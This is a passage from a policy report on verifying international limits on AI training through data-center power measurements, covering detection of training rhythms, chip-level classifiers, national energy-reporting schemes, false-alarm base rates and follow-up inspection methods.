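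If training and another workload produce identical power readings, no test of those readings can tell them apart, and more data from the same meter would not help.

Some periodic loads other than training are likely to occur in practice. A company that evaluates a model on a large set of questions runs the same calculation repeatedly, and some operators dedicate groups of servers to processing prompts, which can also fall into a regular cycle. The chips themselves can also produce cycles. Measurements of a single A100 showed one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, caused by the chip's power management. This cycle should matter less at a large site because the chips' controllers are not synchronized. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep a list of the periodic signals their own instruments produce. A verifier could do the same for each facility, but would need access to the building to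 draw up the list.

Permitted training is a harder case because the drafts that cap training at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP allow smaller runs, which also have a cadence. The cadence shows how long one iteration takes but not how many iterations the operator will run or how much computation each one involves, so the tracker can't distinguish a run of 10^23 FLOP from one of 10^25. To estimate a run's size, a verifier would have to rely on total energy again, which sets only a loose limit on hidden computation.

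The method therefore suits a site that has declared only inference. A strong, lasting rhythm in that site's power load needs an explanation, whatever the size of the run. The verifier would expect a rhythm at a site permitted to train.

### Measurements from real sites

The simulation's parameters come from published measurements. Ko and Zhu reported that their simulated loads resembled public power records and matched the experience of data-center engineers, but they couldn't test the match numerically because companies keep facility-scale measurements private.

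Research on the grid effects of AI has the same gap. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) notes that studies of whole facilities have built their load profiles from readings on individual chips. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025), for example, generates a data-center load from measurements of a chip. This method assumes that the chips run in sync, which is what a verifier would most want to check.

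The Meta paper comes closest to directly confirming that training is visible in a facility's load. Ardestani and colleagues report measurements from a 150 MW site with about 83,000 Blackwell-generation Nvidia GB200 chips. When one training run takes up most of the cluster, they write, the dips in individual chips' power draw add up to swings across the whole data center that are large enough to threaten the grid or damage equipment. They also found that even in synchronized training, different racks reach their power peaks a few milliseconds apart, which is far too little to blur a rhythm that repeats once a second.

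A regular oscillation can also be measured from outside a site. Mughees and colleagues describe an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in the part of Northern Virginia's grid that serves its data centers. Grid instruments recorded it over several months, and the utility, Dominion Energy, traced it to a single campus. This shows that a utility can trace an oscillation on its network to one customer. It is not evidence that the tracker works, because the oscillation was about ten times faster than the iteration cadence.

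### Power smoothing

The load swings that would help a verifier also cause problems for the grid. Supply and demand have to balance at every moment, which is harder when a large site repeatedly drops and regains much of its load. Grid operators are starting to limit how fast large customers' loads may change and how strongly they may oscillate. Data-center operators are responding with equipment that smooths the load, for reasons unrelated to concealment.

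*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) describes a type of rule that limits how much a site's load may change each second to a set share of its contracted capacity. If every rack obeys the rule, so does the whole site. The paper proposes a rack power supply that lets slow changes through and absorbs fast ones, regardless of the training run. *EasyRider* proposes another rack power supply. Applied to a power record from a commercial rack, it spread millisecond changes over 30 seconds or more. A meter upstream of such a rack would record a nearly flat load instead of the rhythm of training.

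Most data centers have batteries for power cuts, but those batteries would not usually smooth out the rhythm of training. They hold a few minutes of power and are not meant to charge and discharge repeatedly, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026). Smoothing needs dedicated storage, which inspectors could look for. Where the verifier has to put the meter depends on where that storage is.

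If the storage that flattens the load sits next to the building's grid connection, a meter between it and the chips would still record the rhythm of training. A meter on the storage would too, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to be there too.

Moving the meter closer also makes a small run easier to find. The next table uses the layout of Meta's 150 MW site, which has five buildings with four halls each and three main switchboards per hall. The last column gives the share taken by a 0.42 MW run, assuming all its chips are on one meter. A run of that size would use 320 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

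| Position of the meters | Number of meters | Load behind each | Share taken by a 0.42 MW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole site | 1 | 150 MW | 0.3% |
| buildings | 5 | 30 MW | 1.4% |
| main switchboards | 60 | 2.5 MW | 17% |
| racks of 36 chips | about 2,300 | about 50 kW | all of the load in 8 or 9 racks |

At the switchboards, the training run's share of the load is close to the smallest the researchers tested. But 60 meters are far more than the few Baker and colleagues expected to need for a whole data center, and installing 2,300 would be nearly as much work as fitting devices to individual servers.

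Even rack meters may fail to detect training. Meta smooths its load with software on the chips, and Ardestani and colleagues report that this software completely removed the training pulses on a region-wide cluster. If the chips draw steady power, no meter in the building will record the training cadence. The verifier would then have to ask the operator to account for the smoothing or look for a signal finer than the cadence. The simulation did not include complete smoothing, so its detection rates and estimates of the cost of hiding do not apply to such a site.

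### Readings from individual chips

Researchers have detected training in measurements of real hardware, but only close to the chip:

| Study | What it measured | Hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current in the chip's power cable, 10 million readings a second | one H200 | 97% of recordings classified correctly |
| Rahman and Tajdari | nine of the chip's own counters, once a second | nine Nvidia models | 98.2% classified correctly |
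| Kimpson | current in the chip's power cable, 200,000 readings a second | one H200 | at least 99.9% of training flagged as undeclared |

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cable that supplies most of an H200's power. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They used a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and other work, and tested it on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

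The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's power draw as it updated the weights, a step that inference lacks. Power drops because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory. Unlike the iteration cadence, this signal comes from a single chip and doesn't depend on chips being synchronized. Almost all of the useful information lay below 20,000 Hz. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so cheaper instruments might be enough, but that rate is thousands of times faster than a facility meter needs.

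*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. One reading a second is too slow for a facility meter to reveal training, but it was enough here because the method used nine signals from each chip rather than one for the whole building. The classifier wrongly flagged 3% of permitted work, which would be about 3,000 chips at a site with 100,000. It was more than 90% accurate on types of data-center chip it had not trained on.

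However, the operator controls the software that reports these readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chips have hardware that stops the operator from altering the readings. An outside probe doesn't need this hardware, but someone has to install the probe on the operator's servers and guard it. In both studies, detection was much weaker against the best-disguised training, falling to between 43% and 48% in the worst cases. Gargiulo and Kulp brought theirs back to at least 98% with an additional test.

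A classifier can also fail on ordinary work that was not covered by the examples it learned from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. One version flagged every recording of prompt processing as training, while the other flagged 2.4%. A verifier could not have known from either version which result to expect.

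Kimpson's own method learns from recordings of the work that the operator has declared, with no examples of training. In his test, the declared work was generating tokens, processing prompts and sitting idle. An algorithm learns what these recordings have in common and flags any five-second stretch that differs too much from them. It raises an alarm when three out of five successive stretches are flagged. On a day of test recordings, the method detected all 188 episodes of training inserted into declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

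However, the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It generated tokens for less than half an hour, and the lack of false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, since the method flagged scientific computing as readily as training.

This weakness matters less under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run, because any undeclared work would break the rules. Operators could also declare the harmless rhythmic loads that confuse the tracker and let the verifier record them.

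The method depends on the quality of those recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for almost all of every idle period, which a verifier would notice at once. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm, so he recommends that the verifier supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training jobs. The recordings also have to cover several days, because a monitor based on a short sample from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work when the chip repeated it on other days.

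Kimpson tested one 168-million-parameter model on one chip. A commercial site may serve dozens of models under changing demand, and the verifier would need recordings of each. He did not measure how quickly the recording work would grow, or whether one probe could cover several chips.

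## What data centers must report, and what a verifier would need

A verifier needs at least two power readings a second to identify training from the shape of a load, taken between the chips and any equipment that smooths their power. No reporting scheme that the United States, the European Union or China has adopted or proposed is known to collect anything close to that. Most are limited to one figure a year, and the U.S. federal government doesn't yet have even that for most American data centers.

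### The American survey

The EIA already runs ten surveys of the electricity industry. They collect data from the organizations that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025), not from customers. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* notes that utilities usually report their sales in four broad categories, residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so a data center's use is typically included in the same total as that of offices and supermarkets.

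Researchers therefore have to estimate data centers' electricity use from the outside. A Harvard-led team located 403 of the largest US data centers and their building footprints, estimated how much power each could draw, and arrived at about 82 TWh a year. TechRadar's *So much for green AI* gives the range as 68 to 99 TWh. That 31 TWh spread would power about 34 runs of 10^27 FLOP. In Virginia, Grist reports, the 142 sites in the study used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, while the utility Dominion Energy estimates that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The two percentages are shares of different totals, and the Harvard team counted only large sites it could verify, but Dominion also has billing data that the researchers lacked.

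In March 2026 the EIA began asking operators directly through three voluntary pilot studies, with web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and planned to ask each for the energy use of at least one site, so a company with a dozen sites could meet the request by describing one.

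The pilots were meant to test the survey questions. EIA (2026) described the pilots in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for a mandatory annual survey. The questions cover annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, power usage effectiveness, servers, and the building's type, age and floor area. Each site gets only some of the questions, and the answers will not count as official statistics. EIA promised more pilots in at least three other states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory national survey.

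The EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarizes the notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Form EIA-872 would go to every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The EIA expects about 1,400 sites to file once a year, which would take them a combined 12,200 working hours. The first survey would run in 2027 and ask about 2026. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

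The EIA estimates 8.7 hours of work per site, so it evidently expects operators to copy figures they already have, such as the year's total from their bills. The notice doesn't list the questions or say whether operators must answer, although the April letter described plans for a mandatory survey. A voluntary form would be much less useful to a verifier, since an operator with something to hide could ignore it.

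The legal coverage is fairly wide. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report drawing on the American legal publisher JD Supra, says the definition includes whole buildings and marked-off parts of buildings, their cooling and backup power, and campuses whose buildings share a power supply. Even so, 1,400 is far below the roughly 5,000 data centers that TechRadar reports for the country. Most of the rest are presumably too small or belong to a campus that files one return.

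A 1 MW threshold works for national statistics because small sites add little to the total, but it is less suitable for a verifier. One megawatt of computing equipment is about 770 H100s, which can perform 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days.

### Figures from utilities

Congress has passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is mostly about permits for energy projects. According to 商傳媒, it also directs the EIA to revise Form 861, the annual report that utilities file on their sales, so that computing sites become part of the regular statistics. The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next*, 2026). The House followed on 1 December, 249 to 176, and Mother Jones expected President Trump to sign it (*Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill*, 2026). The White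 House celebrated the vote the same night in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026), so a veto looks unlikely.

According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the September draft, the reporting section covers "data center entities." The draft defines these as customers, or groups of customers at one location, whose main purpose is to house equipment that processes, stores or transmits data. The definition leaves out computing that only supports another business, so a carmaker with a large AI cluster in one of its plants might fall outside it. Senators renegotiated the bill's data-center provisions in November, so the final wording may differ.

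The operator fills out Form EIA-872, but the utility reads its own meter and has a financial reason to read it correctly. A verifier who suspected an operator would therefore prefer the utility's figure, even if both figures covered the same year.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate power grid, has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more for a register of large loads. 商傳媒 links this rule to PJM, which operates a large grid in the eastern United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, has asked FERC to approve standards for computational loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

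The NERC proposal is the most likely place for a rule on fast recording. In 2024, 60 data centers in Virginia dropped off the grid together, which gave engineers good reason to want detailed records of how such sites behave in a disturbance. NERC already requires recorders at selected points on the grid to store at least 30 readings a second, 15 times the minimum for detecting training. 商傳媒 reports the size and voltage thresholds of the new standards but no recording rate. If NERC required recorders at each large site, grid engineers would have data that a verifier could use, but only for sites above 50 MW where the recorder is on the chips' side of any smoothing equipment.

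Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, a bill still before Congress that would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from sites above 50 MW that house equipment for AI training or inference. The reports would cover environmental impacts and would be public, apart from confidential commercial information. The agency could fine an operator whose report was six months late. Draft California legislation, reproduced in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*, sets a lower threshold of 500 kW of computing equipment.

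### Europe and China

The European Union chose the same 500 kW threshold and started earlier. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that supplies the details, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing power report annually to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024. Operators report the site's total energy use, the energy used by the computing equipment alone, and figures on water, waste heat and renewable power. The figure for computing equipment would be useful to a verifier because it excludes cooling, which varies with the weather.

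However, the Commission publishes only totals and averages for member states and the Union, and the regulation keeps figures for individual sites confidential. The directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, which are among the sites that the other side in an AI treaty would most want to see.

China's Energy Conservation Law requires any organization that uses more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, counting all forms of energy, to report annually to the authorities. At the usual Chinese conversion of 0.1229 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour, that is about 81 GWh of electricity, or a constant load of 9.3 MW. The government has also been connecting these users to an online monitoring system, which could give it more frequent data on its large data centers than the US government has on American ones.

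A foreign verifier would gain little from that system, because it would need Beijing to share the readings and would then be relying on the government whose compliance it was checking. China would have the same objection to figures from the EIA. Domestic reporting rules are written for a state that wants accurate information from companies, but an agreement between states has to allow for a government that knows about a secret training run and helps conceal it.

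### Power that never passes a utility meter

Some data centers don't get all their power from the grid. *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*, from the Institute for Energy Research, a US advocacy group, cites a count by the research company Cleanview of at least 46 data centers with a combined capacity of 56 GW that use on-site generation. Most of that capacity cannot be running yet, because at full output it would produce about 490 TWh a year, more than twice what all US data centers used in 2025 according to the Berkeley Lab figures. The IEA's forecast of 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation worldwide by 2030 is probably a better guide to what companies will build.

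Individual projects are nevertheless very large. The institute describes a Meta data center in El Paso, Texas, that will have 813 modular gas generators, and a proposed campus in southern New Mexico, Project Jupiter, with 2,880 MW of its own gas turbines. A tenth of Project Jupiter's output for 90 days is about 0.62 TWh, which, ignoring cooling, is enough for a training run of nearly 7×10^26 FLOP. That electricity would not appear in sales records. The institute says nearly half of the power plants under construction in Texas will supply data centers without connecting to a regional grid.

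Utility statistics miss on-site power entirely, and the Harvard study also left out sites that run on dedicated off-grid gas. The new law adds computing sites to Form 861, but it could also widen this gap. Mother Jones reports that critics expect the law to speed up construction of data centers with on-site power, which the form doesn't cover.

The EIA's pilots do ask about on-site generation, and the European scheme counts a site's total energy use, whatever the source, but both rely on what operators report. A verifier could check gas-fired generation independently using the pipeline company's meter readings. A simple gas turbine needs about 10,000 British thermal units of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so generating 100 MW takes roughly 23 million cubic feet of gas a day. This conversion is rough because a turbine's efficiency can change by several percent with the air temperature and the load.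 The check could show that a site was generating far more than it had reported, but it would not detect the 3% rise in load that a large diversion might cause.

At a site with both a grid connection and generators, the utility's meter records only the difference between what the site uses and what it produces. If the generators run harder, the reading falls even if the chips are doing the same work. The verifier therefore needs a meter on the generators as well, or one downstream of the point where the two supplies join.

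### What each source of data offers

The table compares these schemes with two kinds of instrument already used on the grid. The last row lists what the detection method needs.

| Source | Size threshold | Interval | Origin of the figures | On-site generation | Who sees site-level data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA pilots, 2026 | none announced | annual | operator | yes, at some sites | EIA |
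| Form EIA-872, proposed | 1 MW of computing equipment | annual | operator | depends on the final questions | EIA |
| Form 861, to be revised | no minimum for the customer | annual | utility meters | no | the utility |
| H.R. 9183, pending | above 50 MW | annual | operator | in the site's environmental impacts | the public, except for confidential parts |
| EU database | 500 kW of computing equipment | annual | operator | yes | national authorities and the Commission |
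| Chinese rules for large energy users | about 9 MW all year | annual, plus online monitoring | operator and connected meters | yes | Chinese authorities |
| Utility billing meter | none | usually 15 minutes to an hour | utility meter | no | the utility and its customer |
| Grid disturbance recorder | selected points on the grid | 30 or more readings a second | grid company's instrument | only its effect on the grid | grid companies |
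| Needed to detect training rhythm | every declared facility | at least 2 readings a second | a meter the verifier trusts | yes | the verifier |

Billing meters give far more detail than annual reports, but they are still much too slow to record the power swings of training. Averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most 0.04% of a swing that repeats every second. If a training run on 100,000 H100s makes a 130 MW load swing by 39 MW every second, the 15-minute readings move by less than 14 kW, which is smaller than the meter's error.

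These meters would show a site's daily pattern, though. A long training run keeps drawing power at night, when demand from users falls. If an operator moved a tenth of its serving chips to training, the site's daily rise and fall would shrink by about a tenth. It might be worth asking the operator about that change, but scheduling permitted work for the quiet hours has the same effect, and many companies do this to keep expensive chips busy.

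### Why an annual report would miss a diverted run

The EIA survey would still greatly improve on current statistics. National totals now rest on shared assumptions, which the survey would replace with separate readings from individual sites. Errors in those readings would tend to cancel out when added together.

Suppose all 1,400 sites file returns, they use 234 TWh in total, and each return has a random error of 2%. If the sites are about the same size, the error in the total is 2% ÷ √1,400, or about 0.05% (0.125 TWh). The minimum detectable diversion in that total would be about 0.4 TWh, less than half the energy of one 10^27 FLOP training run. The disagreement between existing US estimates implied a minimum detectable diversion of 133 TWh.

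Real returns would be less accurate than this because some errors would be common to many companies. If they misread the same question and the total came out 0.5% wrong, the minimum would rise to almost 4 TWh. If sites with 5% of the load also did not respond, and the EIA could estimate their use only to within 20%, the two errors together would raise it to between 8 and 9 TWh. That is still about a fifteenth of the present figure, which is a strong argument for making the survey mandatory.

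Even with a more precise total, a verifier would still need to estimate what the total would have been without a secret run. However carefully each site reported, a run of 0.9 TWh would be hidden in the industry's yearly growth (about 42 TWh in 2025) unless someone could predict that growth to better than 1%.

A verifier would learn little from a single site's return. In the earlier example, a 100 MW facility moved 10,000 H100s from serving users to a secret 90-day run. The extra 3.25 MW adds 7 GWh to a year's consumption of 876 GWh, an increase of 0.8% that a modest gain in customers would also produce.

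The EIA's pilot questions cover energy, buildings, cooling and servers, but not the work the chips are doing, so a company could answer all of them truthfully during a secret training run. To be useful against diversion, a form would also have to ask operators to declare what computing they are doing. An operator would then have to make a false statement to hide the run, and someone could check that statement.

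Annual reports would also arrive too late for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, even if the figures were perfect. Form EIA-872 would collect data for the previous year, so a training run from January to March 2027 would appear in returns filed in 2028, at least nine months after the model was finished.

### A record the verifier could use

The equipment is a small part of the problem. A meter that takes 20 readings a second produces about 156 million readings in 90 days, or roughly 620 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Sixty meters, one for each main switchboard at a site like Meta's, would produce about 37 gigabytes.

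The harder requirements concern access and control. The verifier needs to know that the meters cover every cable that can feed the chips, including those from generators and batteries, and that nobody has moved a meter or altered its record. It needs the readings within days, while the operator's logs still exist and inspectors can ask about them. It also needs readings for each named site, but every public scheme in the table except the pending H.R. 9183 combines sites before publishing.

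A verifier could still make use of the national schemes. A survey like the EIA's would list each site's size, equipment and power sources, which would help inspectors decide where meters are needed. It would also give operators practice in measuring the electricity used by computing equipment separately from that used for cooling. In a treaty, each state might submit its national returns as a first declaration, which the other side could compare with satellite images and chip records.

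### Why operators want to keep their load private

Operators are "loath to disclose" how much electricity their sites use, according to Grist, and the Institute for Energy Research cites a *Wired* report that companies treat most details of their energy use as proprietary. They have a real reason to keep these figures private. Anyone who knows that a site draws 130 MW for its servers can work out that it holds about 100,000 H100s, or about 72,000 of the newer Blackwell chips. With the annual energy figure, a competitor can also estimate how busy the chips are, and so roughly what it costs the company to serve a customer. Monthly figures might reveal when a company was preparing a new model. Rival governments could estimate a country's computing capacity in the same way.

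Outsiders can already see a great deal. The Harvard team found and measured 403 large sites without the operators' help. Maksimov argues that when data centers keep the remaining figures private, grid operators have to plan conservatively, which means expensive spare capacity that other customers help pay for. The lack of primary data is also part of the reason that published estimates of the electricity needed for a single query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. Maksimov wants Congress to require data-center operators to file standardized reports that break down each site's consumption.

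As a compromise, the EIA would collect figures for each site but publish only totals. Voltgrid News reports that the survey would come under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which lets an agency use the answers only for statistics and makes it a crime for officials to disclose them. This should reassure operators, and it probably improves the quality of their answers. It also prevents verifiers from using the survey, because investigating a company based on its answers would be enforcement. Form EIA-872 could therefore serve as a treaty declaration only under a different law.

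By contrast, H.R. 9183 calls for public reports on each site. Its exemption for confidential commercial information may keep much of that data from the public, because operators already describe their electricity use that way.

A fast meter need not be more intrusive than an annual form, because the tracking method described earlier doesn't require the site's power draw in megawatts. A device in the building could remove the average load and the slow daily changes, which a competitor would use to estimate capacity and traffic, and send the verifier only the fast fluctuations.

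The device could go further and send out only the score for each five-minute record, which would be 288 numbers a day instead of 1.7 million readings. The score would still show whether something at the site draws power in pulses like a training run, but the agreement would entitle the verifier to know that at a facility declared for inference only. Both sides would have to inspect the device and its software.

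The drawback of this solution is that energy accounting needs the megawatts, as does any estimate of how large a detected run might be. If an operator hid its total load, the verifier would see only the pattern of its fluctuations. Negotiators would have to decide whether to accept that or let a small group of inspectors see the full readings under secrecy rules like those that protect nuclear operators' commercial data.

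## What an alarm from power data would prove

Suppose an agreement puts a fast meter at every declared facility, and the tracking method flags a site that has declared only inference. The verifier then knows that something in the building draws power in a steady rhythm, as training does. It doesn't know how much computation the job has used, which is what determines a breach in most of the drafts. The alarm may also be wrong, and the chance of that depends on how many compliant sites the verifier watches as well as on how good the test is.

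### How often an alarm would be right

Take 1,400 metered sites, about as many as the EIA expects to cover with its proposed survey, and suppose that exactly one of them hides a training run. In the simulations behind *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the test caught 87% of the hardest runs within a day, and the researchers set it to flag no more than 0.1% of compliant sites. A round of monitoring then produces 0.87 true alarms on average and 1,399 × 0.001 = 1.4 false ones:

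chance that an alarm is right = 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 1.4) = 38%

The test wrongly flags only one compliant site in a thousand, but there are so many compliant sites that most alarms are false. Catching more covert runs would barely help. A test that never missed one would raise the share of alarms that are true to 42%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 55%.

The other inputs matter more, and nobody knows them well:

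| Assumption | True alarms per round | False alarms per round | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden run, 0.1% false alarms | 0.87 | 1.4 | 38% |
| ten hidden runs | 8.7 | 1.4 | 86% |
| a one-in-ten chance of a single hidden run | 0.087 | 1.4 | 6% |
| one hidden run, 0.44% false alarms | 0.87 | 6.2 | 12% |
| one hidden run, and 14 compliant sites that always set off the test | 0.87 | 15.4 | 5% |

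If a treaty is working, cheating should be rare, so the 6% may be closer to what a verifier would face than the 38%. The 0.44% rate is the highest that fits the three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The 14 sites represent the 1% of operators who might run a harmless job with a regular cycle for weeks. They would set off alarms every round until inspectors explained them, so the first months of monitoring would probably have the most false alarms.

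The number of false alarms also depends on how often the verifier restarts the test. Weeks of compliant work lower a site's running score, so a secret run that began after them would take longer to set off the alarm. The verifier would therefore have to restart the test periodically, and the 0.1% limit on false alarms applies separately to each test. With daily restarts, 1,400 compliant sites would produce about 510 false alarms a year, and with weekly restarts about 73.

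Even so, the alarm would save inspectors many visits. If they visited every flagged site, they would make 2.3 visits a round on average and have an 87% chance of reaching the right building. If they chose sites at random, they would need 1,218 visits for the same chance. Because an alarm would be right only 38% of the time, it would be a good reason to visit a site but a poor basis for an accusation.

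### Adding a second check

Suppose the verifier follows every alarm with a second check that confirms 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones. This reduces the expected number of true alarms from 0.87 to 0.70 and of false alarms from 1.4 to 0.07, so a confirmed alarm is right about 91% of the time. However, the chance of finding the run also falls from 87% to 70%, unless inspectors keep watching the sites that the second check cleared.

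This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the false alarm came from a harmless job with a regular cycle, such as a bulk evaluation of a model. If the second check also measures power, but closer to the chips, it may respond to the same cycle. If it confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, a confirmed alarm would be right only 50% of the time. If it confirmed false alarms as often as real ones, the figure would stay at 38%, though the verifier would feel surer. In the simulations, some classifiers flagged nearly every harmless rhythmic load, which suggests that this is a real danger.

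Two checks can also miss the same runs. A verifier might apply both a power meter that misses 13% of runs and a second check that misses 20% to every site, and act on an alarm from either. If their misses were independent, the two checks together would miss only 2.6% of runs. If the second check missed every run the meter missed, they would still miss 13%. A second check therefore helps most when it uses evidence other than electricity use, such as network traffic, records or information from people.

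A monitor on individual chips could help resolve an alarm, but it would need an extremely low false-alarm rate to serve as a site-wide alarm itself. Kimpson notes that the alarm rate determines how often inspectors must investigate. Even if each chip raised only one false alarm a year, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27 a day. Kimpson's test monitored one chip doing declared inference for less than half an hour, far too short to show whether the true rate is that low.

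### A false accusation between states

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor in the Arctic Ocean near Novaya Zemlya, the Russian archipelago where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the year before. CIA analysts told senior US officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL (1997), and the United States asked Russia whether it had broken its pledge. Russia denied it and demanded an apology.

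Seismologists then placed the tremor 130 km from the test site, beneath the seabed, and found an aftershock typical of an earthquake. The CIA took until 4 November to accept that the event was not a nuclear explosion, and even then would not call it an earthquake. *Testing the CTB Regime*, an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, adds that about 50 natural tremors stronger than this one occur every day. These tremors create the same base-rate problem as compliant data centers.

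The CIA also had evidence of activity at the test site, which officials continued to insist resembled the activity before earlier nuclear tests (Pellegrino, 2019). Russia said it was conducting subcritical experiments, which do not set off a nuclear explosion and which the treaty permits. The two signals came from different instruments and both were accurate, but the site activity would have occurred with or without a nuclear explosion. Similarly, satellite images of construction or customs records of arriving chips would add little to a power alarm at a fast-growing commercial site, because compliant sites of that kind would produce the same evidence.

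Accusations are hard to take back. The Federation of American Scientists observed that once the allegations had gone up the chain of command, high officials found it difficult to say they were false. Outside seismologists could correct the CIA in 1997 because they had the same data. Power readings from a data center would be confidential, so nobody outside the two governments could correct a false accusation based on them.

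Treating every alarm as a malfunction would also do harm. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating, but that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off a real detection as a fault. When alarms are right 38% of the time, a cheat could plausibly blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants both sides to study the typical false alarms before deployment and agree on an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or intent.

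### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, has the most complete list of checks that could follow an alarm. It describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance alone if states built it fully. It lists power readings that only separate training from inference among 15 supplementary methods rather than as a layer, because they are too coarse to verify compliance alone. Power meters are also part of the analog-sensor layer, where they help show whether declared work accounts for what the chips did.

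| Layer | What it adds to a power alarm | Main obstacle | Would it make the meter unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| security features inside AI chips | a signed record of the code and data behind each result | the verifier may not trust the chips | yes, if it could trust them |
| taps on the network between chips | the data that chips exchange, to compare with the declared work | the fastest links are proprietary and hard to tap | only if the taps cover nearly all traffic |
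| analog sensors, plus re-running declared work | a test of whether declared work is real and fills the chips' time | unfinished methods, perhaps one sensor per chip | no, since a meter is one of the sensors |
| whistleblower programs | who ordered the run and why | a small, loyal team may stay silent | no |
| interviews with staff | explanations that the verifier can compare with each other | staff may lie well | no |
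| national intelligence | evidence gathered without the operator's consent | third parties cannot easily check it | no |

Features inside the chips would answer the verifier's question most directly, but their security record is poor. The paper cites an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this type. If AI chips proved insecure, states might have to replace them, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

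The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could start them soonest. Large models also involve many people who could become witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 85 core contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 222 and Google's on Gemini listed 712. A secret run on borrowed chips might need far fewer people, and AI systems that take over engineering work would reduce the number further. A witness could provide the details needed to make a specific accusation after a vague alarm, but a lack of reports from staff would not prove that a site had done nothing wrong.

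All six layers target the use of thousands of chips over several months. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 3,200 H100s for 90 days falls within that range, but a run of 10^24 FLOP on 320 chips does not. For the lower caps, even all six together might not settle what an alarm meant.

### Visiting the site and counting chips

Unlike a meter, inspectors can look for undeclared cables or batteries and secure the operator's logs. If the operator says that a harmless job caused the rhythm, inspectors can ask for a supervised rerun and check that it produces the same pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as usable now. But inspection is labor-intensive, and inspectors see a site only on the days they visit. They would still need meter data to decide where to go and to learn what happened between visits.

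Counting the chips would show whether the building holds more than its operator declared. Inspectors could do this on the same visit, since chips can carry unique identifiers to compare with the register. A correct count would rule out an undeclared cluster in a back room and set a ceiling on how much the site could have computed. It would not explain the rhythm in the power data, because an operator can divert declared chips to covert training without moving them.

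### Checking the record of work

Next, inspectors could ask what the chips were doing. One method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares the chip-hours that the site used with those that the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × expected utilization)

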